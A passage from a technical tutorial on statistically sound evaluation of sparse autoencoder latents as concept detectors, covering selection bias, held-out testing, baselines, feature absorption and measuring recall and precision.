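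Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, found this pattern in simulations. They computed ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the winner among several candidates, without adjusting for the selection. When there was no real difference between candidates, the intervals contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time. This rose to 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one. The tester does not know beforehand how strong the signal is.

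### Choosing and scoring in separate steps

Independent data solves the problem because luck on the selection set does not carry over to the test set. If the tester scored the nine false colour latents on 20 new positives and 20 new negatives, the chance that any of them met the same standard again would be only about 0.5%. Under Russo and Zou's limit, the bias is zero because a choice made on independent data contains no information about the noise in the test scores.

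The procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the labelled data by document, so that all the tokens of a document go to the same side. Keep near-copies together, along with any generated texts that came from the same original example.
2. Search the selection set for the best latent, and write down the latent, its firing threshold, its sign and the way of combining tokens into passages.
3. Repeat the whole search on the selection set with shuffled labels, to find out how high a score the search can reach by chance.
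4. Repeat it with the real labels on an untrained SAE of the same size and sparsity, to find out how much of the score depends on training.
5. Score the chosen latent once on the test set.

The sign matters because some methods look for any difference between positives and negatives. They may return a latent that fires on almost everything except colour words, so that not firing indicates the concept. If the tester decides whether firing or not firing counts as a detection only after seeing the test results, every latent has two chances to score well.

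Dividing by document matters because a latent can respond to something peculiar to one document. If an article about paint contributes tokens to both sets, a latent for that article's subject will score well on both. The same concern applies to lists of words. Chanin and colleagues divided their first-letter data 80/20 and reported results only on the test set. When a vocabulary is divided this way, "short", "Short" and "SHORT" should stay on the same side, because SAEs often have latents that fire on every variant of one word.

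*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares latents from different SAEs, treating each document as one observation, however many tokens it has. Its confidence intervals apply only to groups of latents that the researcher chose in advance or on independent data.

A larger test set makes the test score more precise but leaves fewer examples for choosing the latent. With 200 positives, an even split leaves 100 for the test, and a recall of 0.68 then has a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Using 50 to choose and 150 to test reduces the margin to 7 points. As the table shows, 50 positives and 50 negatives are enough to rule out nearly all of the meaningless latents in an SAE with 16,384 latents. They are too few to decide reliably between two real colour latents with similar scores, so the tester may choose the slightly worse one. The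 test score is still an unbiased estimate for whichever latent the tester chose.

The tester should report the selection score alongside the test score. If F1 falls from 0.69 on the selection data to 0.30 on the test data, the search mostly fit noise. A fall from 0.81 to 0.79 suggests that the latent was chosen because it predicts the concept.

### Baselines from shuffled labels and untrained SAEs

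To shuffle the labels, the tester reassigns them at random among the documents and leaves the texts and activations alone. This breaks any link between the latents and the concept but keeps the number of positives, each latent's firing rate and the overlaps between latents. The tester then reruns the entire search, including any choice of threshold and sign, and records the winner's F1. After 1,000 repetitions, the real winner's F1 can be compared with 1,000 winners that owe their scores to chance:

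p = (1 + number of shuffled winners that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

In the constructed example, the shuffled winners would typically have an F1 of about 0.69, so a real winner with the same score would be unremarkable. A real winner with an F1 of 0.9 would probably beat all 1,000 shuffled winners, giving a p-value of about 0.001.

Shuffling is more reliable than a calculation like the one above, which assumed that all latents fire equally often and independently. In a real SAE, many latents fire on similar documents, so 16,384 latents may behave like a much smaller number of separate candidates. Others fire on nearly everything, which is enough to give them a high F1 on balanced data. Shuffling accounts for both effects without requiring the tester to model them.

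But a low p-value shows only that the winner's firing has some relation to the labels, which may come from something that merely occurs alongside the concept. The shuffled score also doesn't show how much to deduct from the real one. The real colour latent had an F1 of 0.81 and the shuffled winners averaged 0.69, but the latent's true F1 is not the difference of 0.12.

The untrained-SAE baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the SAE's learned weights with random ones. Its latents can still do better than chance, because documents about colour differ from other documents in many directions of the network's activations, and a random encoder row will sometimes align with one of them. This advantage comes from the network and does not disappear with more data. If a trained latent scores higher than it does with shuffled labels but no higher than the best latent of an untrained SAE, it may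 track the concept, but the result gives no evidence that SAE training helped.

Klotz and colleagues measured this effect on CUB and COCO, using activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They increased the size of an untrained SAE from 128 to 4,096 latents and picked the latent that best matched each labelled attribute. The average F1 of these matches rose steadily with the number of latents in all four combinations of dataset and model. Comparing raw scores would therefore favour larger SAEs.

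Their matching score is the average, over all attributes, of the F1 of the best match. To compare SAEs of different sizes, they subtract the score that the same search gets on an untrained SAE:

adjusted score = matching score of the trained SAE − matching score of the untrained SAE

With this adjustment, SAEs with more latents did not always score higher. On the bird photographs with CLIP, the score peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK SAEs and at 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, it rose until 2,048 latents and fell at 4,096.

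The adjustment does not replace a test set. Klotz and colleagues choose a latent and calculate its reported F1 on the same labeled images, and they don't describe splitting the data. Their main comparisons average over many attributes and give the trained and untrained SAEs the same opportunity to score well by luck, so the subtraction removes much of the distortion. But it leaves three problems for a claim about one latent.

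The adjusted score is the latent's F1 minus the untrained average, so it does not estimate the latent's F1 on new images. Suppose the best latent for "striped belly" has an F1 of 0.80 and the untrained average is 0.40, which gives an adjusted score of 0.40. If the latent does track striped bellies and the dataset is large, its F1 on new images might be 0.78. The best latent for another attribute might have an F1 of 0.45 and an adjusted score of 0.05, but an F1 of 0.10 on new images.

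The baseline is also a single average over attributes, so it cannot correct for two effects that depend on how common an attribute is. A few chance firings can change F1 a lot when an attribute has few positives, and a latent that fires on most images already scores well on common attributes.

A search always selects a latent, even if the SAE has no suitable one. Klotz and colleagues looked at the four images that most strongly activated the latents selected for "purple underparts", an attribute that is rare in the bird photographs. None of the birds had purple underparts. The researchers suggest that there were too few examples for the SAE to learn a latent for the attribute. A baseline averaged over 312 attributes would not reveal this failure, but a score on separate images probably would, as long as they included enough birds with purple underparts.

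### When positives are scarce

When a tester has only 30 or 40 positives, splitting them between choosing a latent and scoring it leaves few for each step. Cross-validation uses every document for both steps, but never in the same round. With five folds, the tester sets aside a fifth of the documents, uses the rest to choose the best latent, and scores that latent on the documents set aside. After doing this for each fifth, the tester adds up the true positives, false positives and misses and calculates the scores from the totals.

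The result describes the search more than any one latent, because the search may select different latents in different folds. In the constructed example it usually would, and the pooled scores would be close to the true recall of 0.2 and precision of 0.5. If the search selects the same latent in every fold, the pooled score at a fixed threshold is exactly that latent's score on all the documents. Selecting the same latent each time shows that the choice is stable, but it provides no new data on the latent.

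Cross-validation works only if the tester repeats the entire search inside each fold. For example, researchers in one brain-imaging study reported 91% accuracy in distinguishing 17 people with suicidal thoughts from 17 without, testing their classifier on one held-out person at a time. The classifier used responses to 6 of 30 words in 5 of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Körding (2021), in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, concluded that the researchers had chosen these words and regions using everyone's data, including that of the people held out for testing.

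When Verstynen and Körding reran the classifier with all the words and regions, its accuracy fell from 91% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Restoring only the selected regions gave 59%, and restoring only the selected words gave 65%. The added words and regions may have caused some of the drop because they were uninformative, so the 50-point difference doesn't measure selection bias alone. Verstynen and Körding also had to infer part of the procedure because the original researchers had not shared all of their code. Still, the held-out tests could not support the 91% figure if data from the people in those tests had been used to choose the features. A tester who picks a latent using all 40 documents and then cross-validates only its threshold makes the same mistake.

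Another option is to choose and score a latent on the same data, then correct the confidence interval for the search. Neufeld and colleagues review methods that do this by conditioning on the selection. A conditional interval compares the observed score only with scores that would have led to the latent being selected, whereas an ordinary interval compares it with all the scores the latent might have had. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the selected latent's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score.

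The width of this interval depends heavily on how far the chosen latent beat the runner-up. Suppose a tester chooses by recall, and the winner fires on 18 of 30 positives, for a recall of 0.60. If the runner-up fires on 9, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.42, with or without the correction. If the runner-up fires on 17, the uncorrected lower end is still 0.42, but the corrected one falls below zero, which is uninformative because recall can't be negative. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that fully conditional intervals can be infinitely wide on average. A tester most needs the correction when there are thousands of candidates and few positives, but near-ties are common in that situation, so the method works least well there.

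In data carving, the tester chooses the latent using part of the data, then calculates the interval from all of it, conditioning on that choice. This uses more information than a simple split, but little ready-made software exists for it. Data thinning instead divides each observation into two independent parts by adding carefully chosen noise. The standard example requires a normally distributed measurement with a known variance, so it doesn't apply to yes/no labels or to whether a latent fires.

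These corrections also require a precise description of how the data led to the choice. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, automate this for selection procedures written as code. Their program runs the procedure on a line of slightly altered datasets and records where the result of each comparison in the code changes. From this, it identifies which of those datasets would have led to the same choice and calculates a valid p-value. One procedure they test keeps the features most correlated with an outcome, which is much like searching for a latent.

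Their method assumes the outcome is normally distributed with known covariance, so it does not directly fit yes/no concept labels. It might suit a graded label, such as the average of many annotators' ratings. Even then, it would give a p-value for the hypothesis that a feature's regression coefficient is zero, not a corrected recall or precision.

No such program can describe a tester who reads some examples, finds them odd and moves on to another latent. Neufeld and colleagues point out that splitting the data allows this informal exploration, because the test set stays independent no matter how the tester chose the latent. When positive examples are scarce, it may be best to use all of them to choose the latent and then label new documents to test it. With only fifty new positives, the margin of error would be wide, but the score would need no correction for the search.

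### Less visible leaks

A tester can follow all these steps and still let the test data influence the result, for example by changing the definition of the concept. Suppose latent A, with its recall of 0.68 on 1,000 colour words, misses all 120 uses of "gold" and "silver". The tester decides that these words refer to metals and removes them from the positives. Recall rises to 0.77 (680 / 880), although the latent has not changed.

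The new definition may well be better, since the latent might track hues rather than metals. But the tester found it by looking at the latent's mistakes, so it will fit those mistakes better than new ones. Russo and Zou describe the same problem with an invented analyst who is looking for genes related to weight change. He has data on 2,000 genes and weights from three dates, and he looks at the data before choosing which two dates to compare. He reports one correlation, but his search could have led to any of 6,000. Each definition that a tester would have accepted adds to the search in the same way. The solution is to treat the old test set as selection data, write down the revised definition, and score the latent on new documents.

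Reusing the test set causes a similar bias. Suppose a tester finds the first latent's score disappointing, tries four more on the same test set, and reports the best. If all five have a true recall of 0.60 and the test set has 50 positives, the best measured recall will average about 0.68, assuming independent errors. This bias is smaller than in a search over 16,384 latents, but readers cannot know about it if the tester does not mention the other four.

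If the tester fixes the five candidates beforehand and reports them all, wider confidence intervals can account for comparing them. The Bonferroni correction gives each of the five latents a 99% interval, so that all five intervals contain their true values at least 95% of the time. Neufeld and colleagues show that this guarantee holds only on average. In their simulation with one better candidate, corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a worse candidate won by chance.

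The SAE may also have been trained on the test data. SAE training uses no concept labels, so it cannot fit a latent to the labels directly, but latents may respond more cleanly to training inputs than to new ones. Klotz and colleagues trained their SAEs on the full training sets of CUB and COCO. On held-out bird photographs, the reconstructions of their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs got worse as the dictionaries grew, which they interpret as overfitting. An SAE trained on a small collection should therefore be tested on data it wasn't trained on. The risk is smaller for an SAE trained on billions of tokens, but testers who use documents from a popular public dataset should still check whether the SAE was trained on them.

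## Measuring recall and explaining the misses

Running a chosen latent on all the concept-positive test contexts gives its recall and a list of misses. Reading the list takes longer than computing recall, but it shows what the latent leaves out. Latent A, the narrower of the two colour latents, has a recall of 0.68. It could be missing about a third of the uses of every colour, or catching some colours nearly always and others nearly never. Sorting its 320 misses by word shows which is the case.

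| Colour words | Number in test set | Latent A fires | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| "gold" and "silver" | 120 | 0 | 0.00 |
| "blue", "green" and "yellow" | 400 | 396 | 0.99 |
| "black", "white" and "grey" | 230 | 226 | 0.98 |
| Rarer words, such as "magenta" | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |

Latent A detects most colours almost perfectly, but 190 of its 320 misses are the word "red". You can't see this from the average recall, which also depends on how often each colour word appears. Latent A's recall would be 0.44 in text where "red" made up half of all colour words and the others kept their relative proportions.

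Colour words can be divided into subtypes by word, but other concepts may divide better by language, topic, capitalisation or position in the sentence. Each subtype needs enough examples, because a latent that misses all five examples of a subtype could still have a true recall above 0.4 on that subtype. Where possible, the tester should choose the subtypes before looking at the misses, and should use new documents to confirm any subtypes that the misses suggested.

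Each group of misses then needs an explanation. The "gold" and "silver" misses may be labeling errors, if those words often refer to metals. In other cases, the network may not represent the concept on that token, or it may represent it but the chosen latent does not activate. A linear probe trained on the same activations helps distinguish these two cases. If the probe detects the concept, the latent fails to capture something the network represents. The network probably does not encode the concept clearly on that token if the probe misses it too.

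### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues made this comparison for all 26 first letters. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They fitted probes to the activations at the new word and scored the probes and the latents on held-out words. The model did the task well for long and short tokens, so few of the misses occurred because it couldn't spell the word. They tested the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the letter latents did not match the probes' F1 in any of them.

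Much of the gap depended on the SAE's sparsity, since a low L0 favours precision and a high L0 favours recall. Mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 differed between letters, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available, so Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these averages as a recommended setting.

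They examined one miss in detail, the S detector's failure to fire on "short", mentioned earlier. In this SAE, at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, the S detector is latent 6510, and latent 1085 fires on "short" instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually activates, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have added.

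To find out whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent's activation to zero in turn. This is called ablation. They measured the effect on

m = logit of the correct letter − mean logit of the other 25 letters

where a logit is the score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6. The effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

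Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", and losing that meaning could have caused the drop in m. So Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the latent's contribution and ablated only what remained, the part unrelated to the letter. This had no significant effect. Together, the two results are good evidence that the model got the first letter of "short" from the S component of latent 1085. They cover only one word in one SAE, with a prompt that asks for the first letter.

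An editing experiment also shows that averages can hide misses. Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's first letter and turned on the latent for another letter, to see whether the model would name the new letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the average change was substantial, but for individual words the edit sometimes worked completely and sometimes had no effect.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

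An SAE trained to keep few latents active can use one latent instead of two when one concept implies another. For example, every "short" token starts with S, so a latent for "short" can convey both facts without the S latent activating. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) mention red and colour as another such pair in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. Latent A's misses fit this pattern if the SAE also has a latent for "red".

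Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known features, each a direction in a 50-dimensional space at right angles to the others. Every input was the sum of the features present in it. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million inputs.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, while keeping feature 1's frequency at 5%. Latent 0 still had the right decoder direction, but it fired only when feature 0 occurred without feature 1. Latent 1 fired on feature 1, and its decoder direction had become the sum of features 0 and 1. The latents for the two independent features did not change.

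A short calculation shows why training favours this result. Let c and r be perpendicular unit vectors, with c the direction for colour and r the direction for red. An ordinary colour word has the activation c, and "red" has c + r. The degree of absorption is δ, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour latent | c − δr | c |
| Red latent | r | r + δc |

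On "blue", the colour latent has an activation of 1 and the red latent has 0, which reconstructs c exactly. On "red", the colour latent has an activation of (c − δr) · (c + r) = 1 − δ, and the red latent has 1. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)c + (r + δc) = c + r

This is exact for every value of δ, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to avoid absorption. The sparsity penalty gives it a reason to choose absorption. The two activations on "red" sum to 2 − δ, so if a share p of inputs are "red" and a share q are other colour words, the average penalty is proportional to

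p(2 − δ) + q

It falls steadily as δ rises. With the toy model's frequencies, p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption.

In this proof, the red latent's decoder direction can grow longer as it absorbs the colour direction. Many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so the red latent must activate more strongly instead. The sum on "red" then falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, rather than to 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less.

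Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied slightly, its latent still fired alongside feature 1, but its activation was 0.22, compared with 1.00 without feature 1. The latent stopped firing when feature 0's strength dropped to 0.75. In another run, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 5% of the time, and feature 0's latent had an activation of 0.67 when both were present. With a firing threshold of zero, activations of 0.22 and 0.67 both count as hits, but with a threshold of 0.5, the weaker one is a miss. Raising the threshold to improve precision may therefore cause misses specifically on the subtypes that have their own latents.

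Training also favors absorption in SAEs that limit the number of active latents directly, even without a penalty on activations. Combining two concepts in one latent allows another latent to be active within the limit, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on a similar toy model with 12 features.

### Measuring absorption

Many latents fire on each token, so a more specific latent firing on a miss does not prove absorption. Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure to count only convincing cases.

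1. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the best one, and add another if including it in a small probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. This allows for feature splitting, such as separate latents for "l" and "L".
2. Collect the words on which all the main latents are silent but a linear probe on the network's activations gives the right answer. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
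3. On each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating each active latent.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect on m exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of words the probe classifies correctly as having the letter

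Suppose a colour probe correctly finds 940 of the 1,000 colour words, including all 190 uses of "red" that latent A misses. If the latent for "red" meets the conditions on 170 of those 190, the absorption rate is 170 / 940, or 18%. Absorption would also explain 170 of latent A's 320 misses, or 53%. The second percentage is more useful for explaining one latent's recall because it is a share of that latent's misses, while the first is a share of the words the probe finds.

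Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting cases. They report that any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would detect splitting well, that nearly any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 would do, and that a lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well as 1.0. These ranges come from tests on first letters, and anyone testing another concept would need to check them again.

The measure does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At about layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer. From that layer on, ablating a latent at the word's position has little effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter. The measure also misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction, or in which the main latent fires weakly. Chanin and colleagues therefore think their rates are probably underestimates.

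Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure after manual inspection turned up absorption that the original had missed. Their version works at every layer and counts partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents. Chanin and colleagues describe how to do this without ablation. For each active latent, the tester calculates the share of the concept direction that it supplies:

share = z(d · p) / (x · p)

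Here z is the latent's activation, d its decoder direction, p the probe direction and x the network's activation vector. The tester adds up the shares of all absorbing latents, since there may be several. Absorption may also be partial, so the tester lets the main latents supply a small share instead of requiring them to be inactive.

This version is faster, but it measures which latents contain the concept direction, not whether the model uses them. kubadvorak argues in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* that it may therefore report absorption where there is none that matters. The blog post compares the two measures on a different property, whether a token begins with a capital letter. The share-based measure gave an absorption rate of 0.12 on 130 tokens, against 0.03 for a random direction. The ablation measure found no cases among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma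 2 2B and none among 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, so the zero does not reflect a failure at the task. At the same layer, the ablation measure detected absorption of first letters at a rate of 0.045. The rate stayed above zero even when kubadvorak worsened the prompts to lower the model's accuracy to about 90%.

The disagreement seems real, but it does not show which measure is wrong. An SAE may spread a common property such as capitalisation over several latents, as kubadvorak suggests. The ablation measure requires one latent with a clear lead, so it would find nothing even if those latents together carried information that the model uses. The evidence is also thin. It covers one property with enough data, one family of models and one type of SAE, and the confidence interval for the rate of 0.12 slightly overlaps that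 of the random direction. A tester who relies on the share-based measure should at least also run it on random directions and confirm important cases by ablation.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including SAEs they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption became more frequent as the number of latents increased and as L0 decreased. In kubadvorak's replication on one set of Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate rose from 0.010 at an L0 of 445 to 0.127 at an L0 of 22. The curve had the same shape for last letters.

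Zhang and colleagues found higher rates in some of the 36 Gemma 2 2B SAEs they tested. Their measure counted a word when all the main latents were inactive and another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the rate was 22–32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. The rate was at most 2.4% in every Top-K SAE with an L0 of 160 or more.

But a higher L0 does not produce a better letter detector. The table gives averages over the 26 letters for three of the wide Top-K SAEs.

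| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a more specific latent fires | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| How often the main latent fires when a more specific one does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Precision of the main latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the main latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, absorption has disappeared, but the typical main latent has high recall because it now fires so broadly, on at least half of the tokens for each of nearly nine letters.

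Both recall and absorption need measuring, because a low absorption rate does not guarantee good recall. The absorption rate never exceeded 7.8% in ReLU SAEs, but in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent took over the rest. Across the SAEs, the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the misses that another latent took over, but at only 0.15 with all misses.

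Zhang and colleagues also found a simpler measure of absorption. They measured the share of tokens on which no main latent fires but a more specific latent does, including a specific latent only if at least half of its firings fall on the letter. Across Top-K SAEs, this share correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based rate. A tester with labels and activations can therefore estimate absorption without a probe, though the evidence comes only from first letters.

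Absorption in real SAEs is less tidy than in the toy model. In one small Top-K SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and a latent for the letters "st" fired on 306 of them. That latent also fires on "estanding", which does not start with S. In general, about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fired did not start with the relevant letter. So the specific concept does not always imply the general one, and the toy run in which the two features usually, but not always, occurred together is probably closer to what happens in practice.

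The pre-activations show how far the main latent was from firing. In Top-K SAEs with k = 20, the main latent had a positive pre-activation on 85–96% of the tokens that only a specific latent caught, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. It didn't fire because other latents had higher pre-activations, which is the rank interference described earlier. The main latent was seldom close to the top k. In SAEs with k of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more latents to fire would recover few of these misses.

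### Misses with other causes

Some misses occur because the model itself encodes the concept weakly on those tokens, so a better SAE would not help much. Zhang and colleagues found such misses when they looked at latents that fire on nearly all of a letter's tokens and on many other tokens as well. The few tokens of the letter that these latents missed were mostly not English. For example, the latent for B missed Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", and the latent for M missed Indonesian verbs with a prefix that starts with M. No other latent had absorbed the letter on the missed tokens. A probe correctly classified a median of only 36% of them, compared with 97% of the letter's tokens that the latents fired on.

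A latent can also go silent on a word because of the words around it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should in principle keep firing on it when "yellow" comes first, joined by others for the colour. The researchers wrote 200 series of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, and put every phrase in the sentence "This is a ...". They recorded the latents that fired on the noun itself and calculated

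lost share = latents active on the bare noun but not on the modified noun / latents active on the bare noun

The share of latents lost was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew with the number of added adjectives and often with layer depth. Part of this loss is inevitable in Top-K SAEs, where a new latent can push out an old one because only a fixed number can be active at once. But SAEs without a fixed limit also lost latents.

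Absorption may account for some of the loss, since a specific latent for the modified noun could replace a general one. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, followed broadly the same trends as the others. Many of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation. When the researchers applied the same SAE to the activations of earlier layers, they found about 60% of the lost latents there for middle layers. At the noun where these latents had disappeared, about 80% of them had a pre-activation close to zero and few had a strongly negative one, so the signal had faded, with little sign that anything suppressed it.

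These percentages do not measure lost recall, because the latents had no concept labels. A latent that detects a noun directly after "a" should stop firing on "shovel" when an adjective comes between them, and that would not be a failure to detect shovels. The experiment also covers only adjectives before nouns, but it does give testers a reason to include combinations in the test set. If latent A fires on "blue" in 99% of plain sentences but in only 60% of phrases such as "a large, faded blue", a test set of simple sentences would overstate its recall on ordinary prose.

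### Testing sensitivity without labels

Labelling positives takes a lot of work, and for most of an SAE's latents nobody has a concept in mind to label. The method of Tian and colleagues, introduced earlier, avoids labels by having GPT-4.1-mini write new texts imitating ones that activate the latent. They define the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts on which it fires. For each latent, they gave the model 15 snippets to imitate, drawn from 2 million tokens of text. Ten had the strongest activations, and the other five were sampled in a way that favoured stronger activations. Each snippet included the ten tokens before and after the one on which the latent fired.

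The prompt contains no description of the latent. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Leaving the description out also makes a failure easier to interpret, since a bad description cannot be the cause.

A failure could still mean that the language model wrote a poor imitation. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people rate 102 texts, each shown next to several real snippets for a latent. Sixty-two were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, 24 were real activating snippets, and 16 came from unrelated latents. The raters did not know which kind each text was. They called 79% of the generated texts and 83% of the real activating snippets indistinguishable from the snippets shown alongside them, and judged only one generated text unrelated.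 They rated every text from an unrelated latent as weakly related or unrelated.

So the low scores do not seem to come from bad imitations, at least for latents that are easy to interpret, the only kind this check included. With only 24 real snippets, the 83% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. At least one of the researchers was also a rater.

The language model mostly did not copy the real snippets. A generated text and a real snippet shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real snippets.

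Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. They also tested seven types of smaller SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, and within each type the wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. At a fixed width, sensitivity rose with L0. Both trends match the first-letter results, where wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, although this test does not identify the cause of a miss.

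Tian and colleagues' averages exclude latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 snippets and latents that often stopped firing when the snippet was cut short. These filters removed 51% of the latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. The remaining latents tend to fire often and depend on only a few words of context, so the results may not hold for rare or complex concepts.

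Sensitivity can also be much higher than recall, because the new texts are modelled on those that already activate the latent. Nearly all of latent A's activating snippets contain colours other than red, so the new texts would too. If they had the same mix of colours as its firings, latent A's sensitivity would be about 0.97, while its recall is 0.68. A latent with high sensitivity can therefore still have gaps, although low sensitivity is good evidence of them.

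### How much recall to demand

The recall a latent needs depends on its use. For finding a few hundred examples of a concept in a large collection of text, a recall of 0.3 may be enough if the examples need not be representative. For estimating how often the concept occurs, a tester can tolerate misses if the recall is known and stable, but a change in the mix of subtypes would distort the estimate. A monitor for harmful requests needs high recall on every subtype, because anyone who discovers a kind of request that it almost always misses can use that kind to get past it.

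Some researchers set a fixed minimum recall to sort through thousands of latents. Danilov and colleagues used 40% in their study of assistants and characters. They chose a low value to allow for feature splitting, in which several latents share one concept and none of them covers all of it.

Setting a minimum recall means assuming something about how many latents share the concept. If the minimum is 40%, two latents that split the concept evenly without overlap both pass, with a recall of 50% each, but three would fail, with 33% each. Nobody knows the number of latents in advance, and it changes with the SAE. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens on which a letter's latent fires in an SAE with about 4,000 latents, and looked for latents that fire mainly on those tokens in an SAE with 65,000 latents and the same L0. They found a median of 579. Most of these were probably latents for single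 words or word parts, so the number of split latents depends heavily on which ones are counted.

Latents also rarely split a concept evenly. In the colour example, a latent that fires on every "red" and nothing else has a recall of only 0.20 for colour, so it falls below the floor. Latent A passes with a recall of 0.68, even though it misses 95% of the uses of "red". The arithmetic also fails when latents overlap, because three latents that each cover half of a concept could all pass.

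Another problem with the higher floor of 60% that Danilov and colleagues set for "you" and "I" is that the right adjustment for repeated words depends on how often they occur. If firings were independent, a latent that fires on 40% of individual pronouns would fire at least once in 64% of samples with two pronouns. With five pronouns per sample, a latent that fires on only 17% of them would reach 60%. A single floor is therefore stricter for short texts than for long ones. Measuring recall on individual pronouns would avoid this problem.

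A floor on recall has to use only the concept-positive samples as its denominator. Danilov and colleagues define their floor as a share of dataset samples, and stories made up 5,000 of their 42,500 samples. If that share is taken over the whole dataset, a latent that fired on every story and nowhere else would reach only 12%, even though its recall for stories is 1.

These weaknesses matter less when the floor is only a first filter. Danilov and colleagues used a floor to keep the number of latents manageable. They then removed latents that depended on the wording of the prompt and required the remaining ones to have a consistent effect on the model's output when steered. However, the floor may have discarded latents that covered a small part of a concept well.

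For a claim about one latent, a tester can set more informative requirements. The required recall should depend on how the latent will be used, and the lower end of the confidence interval should meet it. A recall of 0.44 measured on 50 positives has an interval from about 0.30 to 0.58, so it does not establish that the latent's recall is at least 0.40. The tester can also set a separate minimum for each important subtype. Latent A would then fail as a general colour detector because its recall on "red" is too low, whatever its average. If the subtypes that fail are few and easy to name, the tester can narrow the claim instead. Latent A detects colours other than red, gold and silver with a recall of 0.99 (670 / 680), and the tester can check that narrower description on new documents.

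## Measuring precision on held-out contexts

When every test context has a label, calculating a latent's precision takes one division. Otherwise the tester has to label a sample of the contexts where the latent fires, and the result depends on the sample. Labeling only the strongest activations makes most latents look precise. A random sample of all firings gives a fair average, but it may contain very few strong activations.

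### Sampling at every activation strength

A better sample covers the whole range of activations.

1. On the selection set, divide the range of the latent's activations into bands and fix the boundaries.
2. Run the latent on the test set and count its firings in each band.
3. Draw an equal number of contexts at random from each band. Add some contexts on which the latent does not fire, shuffle everything, and label the contexts without seeing the activations.
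4. Calculate the precision p in each band, then weight it by w, the band's share of all firings:

precision = sum over bands of (w × p)

Latent B, the broader of the two colour latents, fires on 5,000 test tokens with a precision of 0.19. Its firings might divide as follows.

| Activation | Firings | True positives | Share of firings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3,900 | 150 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
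| Medium | 600 | 320 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Strong | 500 | 480 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

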